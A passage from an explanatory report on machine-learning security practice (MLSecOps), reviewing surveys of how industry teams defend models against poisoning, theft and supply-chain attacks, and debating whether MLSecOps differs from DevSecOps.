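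Compliance is also costly. The European Union acknowledges, in the regulation that postponed Article 15, that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The regulation softens the duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the regulation also simplifies documentation for these companies. Money spent on documentation can't be spent on engineers, but none of this proves that the rules made anyone less secure.

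Defenders of compliance reply that it forces companies to make inventories and name owners. ETSI requires an inventory of all assets and how they depend on each other. The MLflow attacks of August 2026 show why this helps, since a company cannot patch or disconnect a server it has forgotten. In the worked example, the bank learned about two unchecked models only because an auditor asked for a second list. When a control fails, the security engineer can go to the named owner, and an audit date gives the owner a reason to fix it.

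The evidence on both sides is thin. ETSI's standard is a year old and ISO/IEC 42001 is three, and there seems to be no good comparison of break-ins at machine-learning teams with and without certificates. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies that seek certificates probably already have larger security teams.

The 2022 study of model cards that Appel cites offers some indirect evidence for both sides. Most of the models had no card, which suggests that developers often skip documentation when nobody demands it. Most of the cards that did exist left out risks and limitations. Requiring a card for every model would have fixed the first problem but could easily have made the second one worse.

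The bank can reduce the problem by choosing controls that sometimes fail and asking when each one last blocked something. It can also add controls that no framework lists. For the gift-card attack, it might make the label audit from the section on training data a formal control. Investigators would check 50 customer confirmations a week, and nightly retraining would stop if more than five proved false. If the bank adds this control to its SOC 2 programme, as Howe did with AI outputs, the auditor will ask for the investigators' results each year.

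## What practitioners do in fact

The bank in the earlier sections signs its models, attacks them before release and keeps logs for its auditors. Researchers who asked real teams about their work found few that do anything similar. Most teams rely on ordinary controls such as access rules, and far fewer defend their data and models against attacks specific to machine learning. This evidence comes from a few small studies, and the most informative are several years old.

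### Interviews and surveys up to 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations by Kumar, Nyström and six colleagues at Microsoft, which sells cloud services for machine learning. At each organisation they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who in some small companies were the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

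Most of these organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking, and none was a start-up, so the average company in 2020 was probably less prepared. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt each organisation most, ten chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose an attack on the supply chain or on software dependencies, which is how attackers later reached LiteLLM's users.

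*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 83 practitioners, conducted between July and October 2020. Although 65% called securing their models important or very important, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks in the questionnaire, which included poisoning and misleading inputs. Those who rated security as important knew no more about it than the others. Practitioners who had worked in machine learning longer tended to know more, but those with higher academic degrees did not.

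Up to half of the respondents had implemented classic measures such as access control. Only a few had used adversarial training, and very few had used differential privacy. Even these figures may be too high, because people who already cared about security were probably more likely to finish the survey. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, only 94 finished, and the researchers excluded 11 of those because they were students.

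*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest survey of attacks, questioned 139 practitioners. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said someone had circumvented their AI systems.

| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Misleading inputs to a model | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
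| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three cases of misleading inputs involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and either delayed or sabotaged the work. A cloud permission check would not have stopped them, because they had legitimate access to the data they were labelling.

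For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why defences were so rare. Only one had put any defence against attacks on models in place, and nearly half did not know that such attacks existed. None monitored their models for attacks. The researchers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and wanted a varied sample rather than a representative one, so these figures do not give an adoption rate for the industry.

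### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies are even smaller or cover only part of the subject. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference, so part of the data may be about three years old. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in their machine-learning projects. People with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. This evidence is weak, because it comes from six such tests on only 12 people, and the results for security would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for repeated testing. But Grosse and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger sample, where people who knew more about attacks on models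 worried more about them.

Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two hacking exercises. In one, the students had to feed false data to a bakery's chatbot until it confused one product with another. Nine had attacked websites in earlier exercises of this kind, but only one had attacked a model. After the two exercises, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security.

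*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry. One said that customers were asking more about security but that the company's models and security systems hadn't changed. Another could not assure clients that the company's AI was secure, because the company's vendors gave no such assurance. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a participant said that verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author was an open problem. OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing software seven months after the meeting, so companies now have a tool for this, but no study has counted how many use it.

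Security tools can also make people overconfident. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* includes a survey of 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be running four scripts that load a shared model, and felt significantly safer when a script used a security feature. Some of that comfort is misplaced, because a scanner recognised none of the attacks in the paper's tests.

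Ordinary DevSecOps appears to be much more common. *Advancing DevSecOps in SMEs* (2025) surveyed small and medium-sized companies. Of its 405 respondents, 68% said they had fully implemented DevSecOps, 22% were adopting it and 10% had not started. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as full implementation, so a company could report it without scanning any notebooks. There seems to be no MLSecOps survey of this size. The monitoring survey in the section on live service had 91 respondents and was mostly about performance rather than attacks.

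### How much of the advice is ordinary security

In 2024, teams had little practical advice to follow. From the 13 sources they kept in their review, Calefato and colleagues identified 15 risks and 27 recommended practices. They say most of these are familiar from general cybersecurity.

| Kind of practice | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security and operations | 16 | Access rules, encryption, firewalls, staff training, plans for incidents |
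| Ordinary methods applied to data or models | 3 | Recording where data came from, signing models, validating inputs and outputs |
| Specific to machine learning | 8 | Adversarial training, federated learning, monitoring a model's behaviour |

Someone else might classify one or two practices differently, but ordinary security would still make up more than half the list. Several of the eight practices in the last row, such as following ethical guidelines and testing a model for fairness, have little to do with attackers.

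The sources did not agree on priorities. Nine of the 13 recommended monitoring the behaviour of models and pipelines, but only one recommended encrypting and signing models, and only one recommended scanning dependencies for known flaws. These numbers reflect what the writers thought of and don't measure how well each practice works. For example, three sources recommended feedback loops and retraining, which keep a model up to date but would also have fed the gift-card attackers' false labels into the bank's next model.

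### Why adoption lags

Data scientists often have little contact with the people and tools that handle security. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, who worked in banking, described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Another considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Their companies' security training covered passwords and phishing, and none of the participants had learned about attacks on models from an online course. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026), a review of 161 studies of how companies handle the wider ethical and social risks of AI, also found limited training and uneven support from employers.

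Responsibility is also split. Boenisch and colleagues found companies of every size where nobody was responsible for securing models. In Mink and colleagues' interviews, data scientists did not know how other teams had collected or checked the training data, and a data engineer did not know what the models would need. This makes poisoning especially hard to handle, because false data enters through one team's work and damages another's. When asked who should defend the model, participants named the security programmer, the IT department, the web developers and the company's owner.

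Defences also take time and money that project managers would rather spend on features. "There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses," one participant told Mink and colleagues. Another, a defence contractor who regularly faced such attacks, estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. A small company could start with much less.

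Concern about accuracy is harder to overcome. About two-thirds of the professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' survey expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study who built financial models said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt. This objection is reasonable for adversarial training, which made the pedestrian detector in the section on release checks slightly worse on ordinary images. It does not apply to signing a model or requiring a login on MLflow, which do not change the model's answers.

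Published attacks often differ from the ones that companies face. Appel cites several research groups who point out that most papers study misleading inputs to a single model, whereas practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft and run models as parts of larger systems. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, saw the same difference when they asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their systems. The participants often drew whole workflows, sometimes with several models. Many also confused attacks on models with ordinary security, sometimes discussing misleading inputs and cryptographic keys in the same sentence.

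A data scientist who reads that researchers fooled an image classifier by changing pixels may therefore conclude, sometimes rightly, that the subject is irrelevant to payments or sales forecasts. Anyone who can query a model can try to mislead it, but one of Mink and colleagues' participants, whose company offered its models to outsiders through an API, believed that this required breaking into the company's internal systems. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders had no access to the training data. Outsiders can nevertheless influence that data indirectly, as the bank's cardholders could by filing disputes.

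Many teams also seem to wait for an incident before they add safeguards. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more safeguards if they had already experienced an incident, expected one or had used AI for longer. Company size made no significant difference. If most attacks on models go unnoticed, few teams will notice an incident that would prompt them to act.

### A separate discipline or a vendor's name for DevSecOps?

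Some of the doubt about MLSecOps arises because Protect AI, the company that did much to promote the term, sold security products for machine learning. It also ran an information site called MLSecOps, which was the source of one of the three definitions that Calefato and colleagues found. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, used nearly the same words in an interview, The Secure Developer's *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*. But Alejandro Saucedo also used the term in the title of a 2022 article, and Zhang and Jaskolka published their paper on SecMLOps the same year.

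Swanson divides MLSecOps into five pillars:

- supply chain vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in the data, code and models that a team builds on;
- model provenance, a record of what went into a model and how it has changed;
- governance, risk and compliance;
- trusted AI, which covers fairness, ethics and bias;
- adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on models and defences against them.

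The list includes some things that are not security. As the first section explained, a model can be unfair without any attacker. None of the five pillars is specifically about logins, cloud permissions or network settings, although Swanson mentions access controls in a Forbes article. In the same article, Swanson advises companies to buy or install model scanners and other specialised tools, the kind of products Protect AI made. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI and completed the purchase that July. Customers can now get these tools from a company that also sells firewalls and cloud security.

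Swanson's technical argument for a separate name is stronger than the sales pitch. Swanson told The Secure Developer that a model, unlike most programs, can start failing because its data has changed. Like Howe, Swanson also pointed to the work data scientists do before they submit any code for checking. Because the bank's fraud model changes every night without a code change, the bank needs audits of its labels, a clean reference set, signatures on its weights and tests with altered frauds, none of which a typical DevSecOps programme has.

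Attackers have also targeted models themselves. Mink and colleagues mention an attack that poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-checking service, so that it flagged harmless files. They also mention attackers who impersonated customers of the Chinese financial company Ant Group by fooling its facial recognition. Scanning source code would probably not have prevented either attack.

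The opposing case rests on known incidents. The MLflow and Ray attackers found servers that required no login, LiteLLM's attackers used a stolen publishing token, and the fake OpenAI repository infected people who ran its script. Existing cloud security and DevSecOps controls address all of these. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, only five of the 15 incidents that could be roughly classified involved machine learning itself. A company with little money should therefore start with the existing controls.

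These incidents are a biased sample, though, because a stolen credential leaves traces in a log, while a poisoned label may go unnoticed or unreported. The incidents are a reason to put ordinary controls first, but they aren't evidence that attacks on data and models are rare.

People once had the same suspicion about DevSecOps. Calefato and colleagues cite a 2016 paper whose title asks whether SecDevOps, another name for it, is "a marketing buzzword". Both the name and the practice of checking code with every change survived. MLSecOps likewise describes a real set of additional controls, but they do not justify a separate department. Mink and colleagues found that data scientists and security staff already work too far apart. A third team with its own tools could make this worse. The bank would do better to add the new controls to its existing DevSecOps programme and have the machine-learning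 engineer and the security engineer run them together.

### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have tested whether teams that adopt MLSecOps have fewer security incidents. Researchers have tested individual defences such as scanners and adversarial training, but a defence that works in an experiment may fail in practice if staff ignore its alarms.

Ordinary software security has somewhat better evidence than MLSecOps, which has no comparison of products made before and after its practices were adopted. Microsoft introduced the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices for its developers, after a computer worm exploited one of its products in 2001. Kumar and colleagues cite a 45% drop in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and a 91% drop from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. The practices may not explain the whole drop, because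 the newer products also differed from the old ones in many other ways. The figures also count vulnerabilities, not break-ins.

A good study of whether MLSecOps reduces attacks would have to be large. If 4% of teams without MLSecOps and 2% of teams with it suffered an attack on a model during the study, researchers would need about 1,140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Grosse and colleagues had 139 respondents in total. Companies are also reluctant to take part. Two multinationals turned down Bieringer and colleagues after internal risk assessments.

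Even a large survey could be misleading. Teams add safeguards after an attack, so those with the most safeguards may also report the most attacks. They may also detect more attacks, since a team that does not monitor its models will report none. A company with hundreds of machine-learning teams could avoid the first problem by introducing the safeguards to teams in random order and comparing the teams that have them with those still waiting.

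Without waiting for real attackers, the company could plant false labels in copies of each team's training data, submit unsigned models for release and leave harmless fake credentials in notebooks, then count how many each team catches and how quickly. This would show whether the controls work when the people meant to use them do so, but not how often real attacks happen.
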